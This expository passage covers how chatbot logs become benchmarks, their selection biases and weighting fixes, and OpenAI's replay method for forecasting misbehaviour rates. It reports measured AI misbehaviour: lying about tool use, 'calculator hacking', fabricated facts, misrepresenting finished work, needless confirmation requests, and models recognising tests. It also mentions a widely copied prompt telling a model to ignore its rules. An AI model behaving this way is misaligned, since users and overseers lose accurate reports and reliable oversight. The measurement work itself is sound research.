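Among 573,453 English conversations from the first release, Gupta and colleagues counted 195,271 (34%) in which users asked for fiction. Filtering out the flagged conversations would remove 35% of the fiction conversations but only 7% of the others, so fiction would make up 27% of the remaining 478,583.

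Researchers may cut a log further before analysing it. *Invisible failures* began with 478,498 English conversations, 85 fewer than the 478,583 above, so the researchers probably started with the filtered version. They then dropped immediate refusals, which they attribute mostly to invalid input, and conversations labelled adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. They drew 100,000 at random from the rest.

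The researchers found failures in 63% of this sample. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. If some of the dropped conversations were mistaken refusals of reasonable requests, including them would have added failures, mostly without any sign from the user, because these conversations ended without a substantive exchange. The overall rate would probably change little if most of the refusals did come from invalid input. But readers cannot tell from the sample how often the chatbot refused, or how well it handled the kinds of requests the researchers removed.

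### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

Lin and colleagues wanted WildBench's tasks to be realistic, varied and hard enough to separate good models from weaker ones, so they applied the following rules to WildChat.

| Rule | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Keep queries of 10 to 3,000 tokens | "Continue" and other very short messages; long pasted documents and programs |
| Keep conversations of up to five turns | Long collaborations, such as a report written in many sections |
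| Keep English only | Nearly half of WildChat's messages |
| Remove toxic conversations | Much of the erotic fiction, among other things |
| Remove queries with a similarity above 0.9 | Shared templates and repeated attempts |
| Keep only the last conversation from each device | Most requests by heavy users |
| Remove tasks that three models all rated easy or very easy | Simple questions and routine edits |
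| Draw 1,500 tasks at random, then review them by hand | Nonsensical tasks |

The language rule causes the most obvious loss. Ma and colleagues found that even in the Australian part of WildChat, 39% of conversations were not in English. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan (not the OpenAI paper with the same main title), concludes that English-first evaluation will miss the typical conversation in those countries.

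Keeping only one conversation per device prevents someone who retries a refused request ten times from contributing ten prompts, but it also leaves only one prompt from someone with ten different needs. This can change the mix of tasks. When Gupta and colleagues limited WildChat to one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

WildBench's use of each person's last conversation may introduce another bias. If people leave a service after a bad reply, their last conversations will contain more failures than their earlier ones. WildBench would then include more requests that the old chatbot handled badly, which would partly offset the absence of requests people held back.

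The difficulty rule works in the same direction. In the invented example from the first section, 100 needs produced 72 prompts for short texts and 2 for long ones. Suppose a difficulty filter removes three-quarters of the short-text prompts and none of the long-text prompts. The benchmark then has 18 short-text prompts and 2 long-text prompts, so long texts make up 10% of it, the same as their share of needs.

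This match is a coincidence and would not make the average score right. The 18 remaining short texts are harder than typical ones, so models will do worse on them. The filter also gives the two surviving long texts more weight without adding any new ones.

Lin and colleagues drew the 1,500 tasks at random so that their mix would roughly match WildChat's. Random sampling preserves the mix of the pool it draws from, but the earlier rules had already changed that pool. They also describe WildBench as more balanced than Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, in each of which one category makes up over half the tasks. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 61.9% of opening messages were requests for help with writing or creative work, and 6.7% concerned coding. A benchmark without a dominant category would be unlikely to have the same mix, although the two studies categorized requests differently.

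### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Li and colleagues, who built Arena-Hard-Auto, selected much more strictly for technical difficulty:

1. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and dropped duplicates, non-English prompts and conversations with more than one turn.
2. They grouped the rest into 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
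4. They discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five.
5. They chose 250 of the 500 or so remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

They also made sure that the final set contained no personal information or offensive content.

The scoring makes it hard for ordinary creative requests to qualify. A request for a love poem can earn points for creativity and specificity, but it requires little technical accuracy or problem-solving, and missing two points excludes it. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored poorly. Lin and colleagues put coding and debugging at over 57% of the resulting benchmark.

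The last step also removes the effect of a topic's popularity. Each topic has about a one-in-two chance of selection and, if selected, contributes two prompts. If a topic contains n qualifying prompts, each prompt has about a 1/2 × 2/n = 1/n chance of being chosen. A topic with 1,000 qualifying prompts therefore counts no more than one with 10. This may help rare types of request, provided they score highly, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of current use.

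Li and colleagues had a good reason to select so heavily. They applied the same method to 150,000 WildChat queries and found just over 4,500 prompts in high-quality topics, or about 3%. They compared a benchmark of 250 of these with one of 250 random WildChat prompts. Model rankings from the selected prompts were much closer to those of Chatbot Arena's voters, with a rank correlation of 0.915 compared with 0.455 for the random prompts. A small random sample contains many prompts that every model answers well, and these do little to show which model is better.

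Selecting prompts this way exaggerates differences between models. Li and colleagues found that stronger models had a clearer advantage on prompts with more points. If A is the stronger of two models, the covariance in the bias formula for the gap between them, Cov(s, qA − qB)/E[s], is therefore positive. The benchmark may rank the models correctly, but A's lead will look larger than it is on everyday requests. Agreement with Chatbot Arena is also limited evidence that the ranking is right for people who don't use Arena, because Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena's visitors and both could share the same bias.

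Resemblance to the source log mattered more in the two log-based benchmarks from 2026 described earlier. K-Bench began with a random sample of sessions, and RealClawBench's makers checked its final mix against the log.

### Whether WildChat has too much fiction

Most of the steps described so far remove requests, but free and anonymous access may have given WildChat too many requests of some types. Gupta and colleagues looked for fiction in WildChat by having a language model read the first three exchanges of each conversation. They defined fiction broadly, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. On 300 conversations they labelled by hand, 97% of the ones the model marked as fiction were fiction, and the model found 94% of the fiction.

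The model was less reliable at finding explicit content. It marked 10% of the English conversations as explicit, but in the hand-labelled sample it missed 31% of the explicit conversations, and 16% of those it marked were not explicit. Correcting for both errors gives an explicit share of about 12%, but this estimate is rough because the sample was small.

The *WildChat* paper suggests that anonymity may attract people who want to discuss things they would avoid on a site that requires registration. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain WildChat's high rate of flagged messages, because LMSYS-Chat-1M's site didn't require registration either and its rate was about half as high. Links shared on Reddit may also have brought particular communities to WildChat. A few persistent users contribute to the rate too. One copied prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules and write erotica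 appears 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users.

Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, perhaps because the companies put it in broader categories. OpenAI's sample also excludes banned accounts. If people hold back prohibited requests when they are logged in, WildChat could contain too many such requests for a benchmark of ordinary ChatGPT use and still be closer to what people want to ask.

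WildChat also seems to have an excess of personal conversation, possibly because of automated traffic. In a comparison by Ma and colleagues, self-expression (chitchat, personal reflection, games and role-play) made up 16.7% of WildChat's Australian conversations, compared with 7.5% in OpenAI's published data. The WildChat share was mostly below 10% until late 2024 and reached 60% in June 2025. That rise falls within the late period of automated traffic that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excludes. Greetings and chitchat also averaged only 1.05 turns, as one would expect if many of them came from programs. Ma and colleagues suggest that users were broadening their use of ChatGPT, but automated traffic is at least as likely an explanation.

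### Role-play on two services

Some role-play is sexual or violent, so if refusals drive people to other services, role-play should make up a larger share of use where models refuse less. Chatterji and colleagues found that games and role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. On OpenRouter, role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this partly to open models' looser content filters.

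The same two studies also differ on programming, which made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but more than half of OpenRouter tokens in late 2025. Many OpenRouter customers are developers, and ChatGPT does not normally refuse to write programs, so a gap this large can arise without refusals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) still leaves out business plans and its coding product, Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents technical use.

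Counting tokens instead of messages also favours long conversations. A chatbot application usually sends the earlier conversation to the model again with every new message. Suppose each exchange adds 400 tokens. In a role-play of 40 exchanges, the first request uses 400 tokens, the second 800 and the last 16,000, for an average of 8,200 per message. If all other messages are single questions that use 400 tokens each, role-play's share of tokens is

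8,200r / (8,200r + 400(1 − r))

where r is its share of messages. With r = 0.4%, as on ChatGPT, role-play would account for 7.6% of tokens. With r = 5%, it would account for 52%. In this invented case, the unit of counting explains much of the gap, but role-play would still have to be about twelve times as common on OpenRouter.

The categories also differ, because OpenAI counts fiction writing separately from role-play, while OpenRouter's role-play category includes adult content and some creative dialogue. OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. These users may care more about price than others do, and role-play is one of the cheaper uses per token. Cheap open models would therefore attract role-play even if every model had the same content rules.

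Adult content made up 15.4% of role-play tokens across all models on OpenRouter. This probably underestimates the requests that a strict service might refuse, because the classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and violent scenes may fall under other labels. Even so, the figure gives little support to the idea that most role-play users came to OpenRouter because another chatbot had refused them.

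Changes within OpenRouter are better evidence that users move between models, because the unit and the categories stay the same. Between May and late 2025, proprietary models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% to 42%, while the share of open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. Some users may have switched to avoid refusals, but new open models also appeared during these months, and users could have switched for lower prices or better writing.

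A change in who has access to a model can change its mix of requests, even if no user changes what they ask for. For most of 2025, programming often made up over 80% of the tokens that xAI's models processed on OpenRouter. In late November, the shares of role-play, technology and academic requests rose noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues link this to free access through some consumer applications, which probably brought in many non-developers. A benchmark drawn from the late November logs would have contained more role-play than one drawn a few months earlier.

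## How well old conversations predict a new model's behaviour in use

A benchmark made of old prompts is useful only if a new model's replies to them resemble the replies it will give its own users. A company with logs from both models can check this after the new model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran such a check at OpenAI on three releases of ChatGPT models. They measured how often the models misbehaved rather than how well they did their tasks, but they used replay, as log-based benchmarks do.

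### From old traffic to a forecast

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. To forecast the behaviour of a new model X from conversations with an older model Y, the researchers take these steps:

1. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one they keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. They have X write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
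3. They search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. They fix the grading instructions for each category of misbehaviour and count the share of replies that fall into it. This share is the forecast.
5. After the release, they apply the same instructions to X's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Here r(X→Y) is the rate when X answers prefixes from Y's traffic, and r(X) is the rate in X's own traffic. The forecast for r(X) is r(X→Y). Each replay covers a single reply. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

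The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Another copy of GPT-5 graded the replies in 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content such as hate or graphic violence. Most of the other nine cover dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

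The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The forecasts therefore apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026. After the model's release, they improved the replay environment and registered new predictions on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so those rates could not have influenced either set of predictions.

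### Which changes the replays predicted

The most important thing to know when deciding on a release is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts from replayed old conversations with those from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real user messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the Challenging Prompts in 54%.

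Those percentages represent 12 and 7 out of 13 cases, pooled over three releases. Three of the six wrong predictions from the Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the random sample was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts, which were selected to be hard, in 7 out of 10. A few more cases could change that margin.

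The forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were mixed. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
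| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a forecast of half the real rate and one of twice the real rate both have an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5 across the three releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was about 21, for calculator hacking.

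Across the 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation comes from the large differences between categories, with fabricated facts about 70 times as common as extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for assuming that rates would not change from GPT-5.2.

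### The forecast of no change

In 11 of the 20 categories, the replays came closer to the new model's real rates than assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates did, but their average score was slightly worse. The registered test did not support the claim that replay is more accurate (p = 0.66).

The scoring rule partly explains this. If K of N real replies fall into a category and the forecast rate was p, the score is

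−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. For a rare behaviour with real rate a, the penalty for a wrong forecast, compared with a perfect one, is approximately

a ln(a/p) − a + p

A forecast of half the real rate therefore carries a penalty of about 0.19a, so the same relative error is penalised 70 times as heavily for fabricated facts as for extremism. The forecast for fabricated facts was so poor that the replays would have had the better average without that category. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI says it suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms for fabricated facts. Dropping a category after seeing the results would not be a fair test, but the reversal shows how fragile a verdict in either direction is.

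Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where it was most needed. It predicted rates better than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other 9. The comparison somewhat favours replay, because the 11 categories were selected for changes that made the assumption of no change wrong by at least a factor of 1.5.

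Before a release, nobody knows which rates will change, so a developer has to start from the changes that replay predicts. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more in eight categories. The real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in the other three: harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

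### Changed requests and faulty replays

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different messages, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

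In the first bracket, the same model runs in the same replay environment and only the source of the prefixes differs, so this factor measures the effect of changes in what users send. In the second bracket, the model and the source of the prefixes are the same, so any difference comes from the replay environment. The two factors can cancel, so the forecast would look perfect if old prefixes doubled a rate and the environment halved it.

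The largest error from changed prefixes was a factor of about 2.5. The replay environment caused most of the worst errors. For calculator hacking, where the total error was a factor of about 21, the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

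This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse old prompts. In the image experiment described earlier, new prompts accounted for about half of the gain from a better model, whereas changes in ChatGPT's traffic shifted these 20 rates by at most a factor of 2.5. But users had little time to discover what had changed, because the GPT-5.2 prefixes date from 11 December to 31 January and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March.

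The prefix factor also includes several things besides user adaptation. Different people may have joined, and news or school terms may have changed the topics. The earlier replies in a conversation also differ, because GPT-5.2 wrote them in one set of prefixes and GPT-5.4 in the other. Suppose a user asks for a chart, the old model fails, and the user asks for a table instead. A replay that starts at the second request tests the new model on a message it might never have received, since it might have drawn the chart.

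Traffic also varies while a single model is in use. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, but for the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI also changed its hidden instructions to the models during these months, so not all of the weekly variation comes from users. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent traffic is probably the best source of prefixes, although they had sampled from longer periods to get broader coverage.

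OpenAI has since changed how it reports the forecasts. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one on the same prefixes:

r(5.6→5.5) / r(5.5→5.5)

The environment's distortion cancels if it changes both rates by the same factor, but not if it affects a behaviour in only one of the models. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic gave a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour, so the environment itself had become fairly accurate for the typical category.

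OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. The detailed evidence on forecasts for ChatGPT therefore still comes from the three earlier releases. The method is still in use, and *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it alongside monitoring of training and internal use.

### New failures and realistic prompts

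Old prompts can reveal failures in a new model that the old model never had. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of GPT-5.1's replies to GPT-5 prefixes would have caught it before release. This was a retrospective test of one fairly common behaviour, so it gives little evidence of how many subtler failures the search would miss.

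Any random sample can miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

Real prompts also have an advantage over invented ones, because models often recognise invented tests and may behave differently in them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The figure was at least 98.9% for the conventional tests they tried, including coding benchmarks and mathematics questions.

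Replays are harder to make realistic when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues used roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a second language model invent the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a replayed continuation mistook the replay for the real one in only 11.6% of cases. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

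Replays have been somewhat less realistic with newer models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the judge mistook the replay for the real session 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% for the older models that produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may be due to Astra rather than the replay. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. The relative difference was about the same after OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test.

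### Forecasts from WildChat

The ChatGPT prefixes were at most a few months old, while many public benchmarks use prompts from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 random WildChat conversations. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, then compared the misbehaviour rates with those in ChatGPT's real traffic.

The mean error for the WildChat replays was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. This is a surprisingly small increase, since WildChat's users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a different website. The replays were less useful for ranking models. They correctly showed which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is significantly better than guessing, but a benchmark with that accuracy would rank many pairs wrongly. The models came from one series, so the differences between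 them were often small.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added GPT-5 and the older reasoning model o3 to the analysis and used 19 categories instead of 20, so their figures are not interchangeable with those in the paper. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts separate common failures from rare ones but give only a rough idea of how common each one is.

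The old prompts also brought out some failures specific to one model. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in ChatGPT, although no chatbot available to WildChat's users had behaved that way. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the ranking from WildChat prompts and the ranking from actual use had an average correlation of 0.57.

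Companies seldom publish their models' full reasoning, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder for outside researchers to detect. Without the reasoning, the mean error for misaligned behaviour rose from 3.6 to 4.0 in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, and from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper's smaller set of models. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

The forecasts were worst in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents: lying about tools, calculator hacking, promising background work, misrepresenting finished work, fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. They report raw errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with a mean error of 3.6 across all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, which include these six. It probably comes from a calculation that omits the paper's small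 correction for counts near zero, so a few very rare behaviours could dominate it. A separate statistical test also found significantly larger errors in the six categories, so it is credible that the forecasts were worse there, even if the factor of 37 is not reliable.

Larger errors there are unsurprising given the prompts. Users of WildChat's text-only chatbot had little reason to send the long, multi-step tasks that people now give to agents. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which handles far fewer agent tasks than Codex, so WildChat would probably predict a coding agent's behaviour even less accurately.

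Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. For 11 of these models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97), but this comparison doesn't show how well either test matches real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults, such as poorly judged refusals and made-up facts, may influence both scores.

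### From misbehaviour rates to capability scores

These studies are the best evidence so far that old prompts can be used to predict some aspects of a new model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests that replay could estimate any property of a deployed model, but the published checks cover only misbehaviour, whereas a benchmark of usefulness has to predict how useful the model will be.

Ranking models also requires more precision than estimating a risk. A forecast of 39 hateful replies in 100,000 still gives a useful idea of the risk if the actual number is 25. In the invented ranking example from the first section, models A and B failed on 11.6% and 12.5% of the logged prompts. The second rate is only 1.08 times the first, so an error by a factor of 1.5 in either could reverse the ranking. Common failures may be easier to forecast than rare ones, but testing this would require scoring a new model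 on old prompts, then using the same grading instructions to score its replies to a random sample of its real traffic.

Such a test would be most informative for a model that can do something its predecessor could not. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to "any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to a model's abilities. For example, the releases they studied did not remove the old limit on long texts, because GPT-5, the earliest of the four models, no longer had it. OpenAI's summary lists users' adaptation to new abilities as a major concern for the method.

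### Requests missing from both samples

A check that compares old traffic with new cannot test forecasts about requests missing from both. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files from both the prefixes and the real traffic they used to check the forecasts, so their comparison cannot show whether the forecasts are wrong about what GPT-5.4 does with an attached spreadsheet. The same problem arises when users hold back a type of request from both models.

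To see this in general, let a_old(x) and a_new(x) be the shares of request type x in the old and new traffic, and let q(x) be the new model's misbehaviour rate on that type. With a perfect replay environment, the check compares

Σ a_old(x)·q(x) with Σ a_new(x)·q(x)

A request type with a share of zero in both adds nothing to either sum, even if the need is common and the model would handle it badly.

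In an invented example, 90% of people's needs are of ordinary types, on which the new model misbehaves 0.1% of the time. The other 10% are of a type that nobody brings to either the old model or the new one, and on which the new model would misbehave 5% of the time. The forecast and the real rate after release are both 0.1%, so the forecast is exactly right (a multiplicative error of 1.0). If people brought all their needs to the new model, the rate would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, almost six times as high.

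The omission shows up only when people start sending the requests they had held back. If half of those requests arrive after the release, the new traffic contains 90 ordinary requests for every 5 that were previously held back. The real rate is then (90 × 0.1% + 5 × 5%) / 95 = 0.36%, which is 3.6 times the forecast. For GPT-5.4, the check covered only the second and third weeks after release. People who had given up on a type of request may take longer than that to try it again, and the check would miss any forecast error caused by this later demand.

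Requests missing from old conversations don't affect a forecast of present use as long as nobody sends them. A small error in the check is weak evidence that the conversations also capture latent demand, the requests users would like to make but hold back. The error would be just as small if users were holding back the same requests from both the old and new models.

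## Correcting the mix of prompts with weights

If a log under-samples a request type, a benchmark maker can give prompts of that type more weight. Pollsters do the same when too few young people answer their calls. Reweighting takes little work because it uses prompts already in the log. But the benchmark maker has to know how much the log under-samples each type, and the log has to contain some prompts of every type.

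### Calculating the weights

Inverse-probability weighting starts from the inclusion probability, s(x). In the two-model example from the first section, one in five needs for long texts reaches the benchmark. Each long-text prompt therefore stands for five needs and gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Four in five needs for short texts get through, so each short-text prompt gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The corrected score is the weighted average

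Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/s(xᵢ)

and qᵢ is the model's score on prompt i. For every 100 needs, the benchmark contains 72 short-text prompts and 2 long-text prompts, so model A's corrected score is

(72 × 1.25 × 0.90 + 2 × 5 × 0.30) / (72 × 1.25 + 2 × 5) = 84/100 = 0.840

The same calculation gives 0.862 for model B. These are the true averages over needs, and B is now correctly ahead.

Post-stratification starts from the target mix, p(x), instead. Each prompt's weight is the target share of its type divided by that type's share of the sample. That gives 0.90/0.973 = 0.925 for short texts and 0.10/0.027 = 3.7 for long ones. A long-text prompt again counts four times as much as a short-text one, so the corrected scores are the same as before. With the log and either p(x) or the relative sizes of s(x), the other can be worked out, but the log alone is not enough to find either.

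Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used post-stratification to rank 28 models. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and collected roughly equal numbers of comparisons from each of 22 demographic groups. They estimated how each model's rating varied by age, ethnicity and politics, then averaged these differences using census weights. Age mattered most, moving a model's rank by an average of 2.8 places. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over.

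These weights correct for who took part but not for what they asked. Participants chose their own topics in a paid study. Searches for information made up 71.5% of their conversations, and requests for technical help made up 2.4%. If people of every age hold back requests for long texts, giving older people more weight will not restore those requests.

### How much data is left

Unequal weights make a score less precise, because a few prompts can strongly influence it. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision. In the two-model example, 1,000 logged prompts would include 973 for short texts and 27 for long ones. With weights of 1 and 4, the effective sample size is 1,081²/1,405, or about 832.

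The long-text score is still based on just 27 prompts, even if a loss of 17% seems modest. If every reply either passes or fails, model A's long-text score of 0.30 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.47. Those 27 prompts account for about half of the sampling variance in A's corrected score. If the two models' successes on a prompt are independent, B's lead of 0.022 has a standard error of 0.018. The weights put the models in the right order on average, but a benchmark of this size could easily get the order wrong.

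A benchmark maker with a large log can avoid most of this loss by choosing prompts in the target proportions from the start. A log of a million prompts with the same mix would contain about 27,000 requests for long texts, so the maker could easily draw 100 of them and 900 requests for short texts. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) recommends sampling this way when the target is known in advance. Hait tested the method by repeatedly drawing from existing results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For one target, sampling subjects in the target proportions instead of equally cut the median number of comparisons needed to identify the better of two models from 33,085 to 25,485.

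### Differences within a request type

Weighting changes only how much each type of prompt counts. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, it reproduces a target population only if the sample covers all the relevant types and the cases within each type are the same in the sample and the population. The image experiment described earlier violates the second condition because people write different prompts for a better model, and giving the old prompts more weight would not reproduce the new ones.

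Weights cannot undo a difficulty filter either. In the earlier example of such a filter, giving the surviving short-text prompts four times the weight would restore the mix of short and long texts, but the easy short texts would still be missing.

Dividing requests into finer types helps because the prompts within each type are more alike. But it also leaves fewer prompts per type, and with enough types, some will contain none. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, grouped Chatbot Arena prompts into different numbers of clusters, from 100 to 600. With more clusters, two models' scores within a cluster were more likely to be too uncertain to tell apart.

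### Request types that never appear

Overlap means that every request type in the target mix has some chance of appearing in the sample. Without it, s(x) is zero for some type and the weight 1/s(x) is undefined. An analyst may not notice, because software can leave that type out and rescale the other weights. The resulting average looks normal but covers only the remaining types.

Suppose 20% of people's needs involve an attached spreadsheet, but the service has no file upload. A corrected score of 0.86 then describes only the other 80% of needs. The model's score over all needs could be as low as 0.8 × 0.86 = 0.688, if it fails on every spreadsheet, or as high as 0.688 + 0.2 = 0.888, if it handles all of them perfectly.

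A very small inclusion probability is nearly as bad. If s(x) for long texts were 0.002 instead of 0.2, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts would contain 0.28 long-text prompts on average, and most such benchmarks would contain none. If a benchmark did include one, post-stratification would give that prompt a tenth of the total weight.

The effective sample size is an unreliable warning here because it is calculated only from the prompts in the sample. In simulations, Bücker (2026, *The price of a weak shadow variable*) found that it was too high when the weights became extreme, because samples tend to lack the rare cases that need the largest weights.

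### When absence depends on the missing request

Weighting also fails if people hold back requests for reasons that the recorded types do not capture. The statistician Donald Rubin's standard classification of missing data describes this problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) applies it to credit scoring, where a lender sees whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan:

- Repayment data are missing completely at random if the lender accepts applicants by lottery.
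- They are missing at random if acceptance depends only on recorded characteristics, such as income. Despite the name, this allows rich applicants to be much more likely to get a loan.
- They are missing not at random if, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, those who would repay are more or less likely to get a loan.

Requests are missing not at random if people who need a long text ask for it only when they expect a good result. Suppose half of the long texts people need are easy ones, on which model A scores 0.5, and half are hard ones, on which it scores 0.1. If 35% of the easy needs and 5% of the hard ones reach the log, s(x) for long texts is still 0.2, but seven in eight of the logged prompts for long texts are easy. A's logged score on long texts is then 0.45, while its true average is 0.30. Even with the correct weights for short and long texts, A's overall score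 would be 0.855 instead of 0.840. If model B scores 0.70 on both easy and hard long texts, its measured lead over A would fall from 0.022 to 0.007.

In this case, the analyst at least knows s(x), which a real log does not reveal. If 2.7% of logged prompts ask for long texts, such texts could make up 10% of needs, with people making a quarter of those requests, or 2.7% of needs, with people making all of them. Model B is better in the first case and model A in the second.

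### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for data that are missing not at random. It models selection and outcomes together. For each need i, let

- zᵢ be the characteristics that affect whether the person asks;
- xᵢ be the characteristics that affect the model's score, yᵢ;
- uᵢ and εᵢ be everything else that affects asking and the score, respectively.

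The person asks if zᵢγ + uᵢ > 0. The score is yᵢ = xᵢβ + εᵢ, and the analyst sees it only if the person asks. Heckman assumed that u and ε follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If u has a standard deviation of 1 and ε has a standard deviation of σ, the average score among requests that people make is

E[yᵢ | asked] = xᵢβ + ρσ·λ(zᵢγ), where λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c)

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The last term is the selection bias. It is zero when ρ is zero, that is, when the unrecorded reasons for asking are uncorrelated with the score. Otherwise, it is largest for requests that people seldom make.

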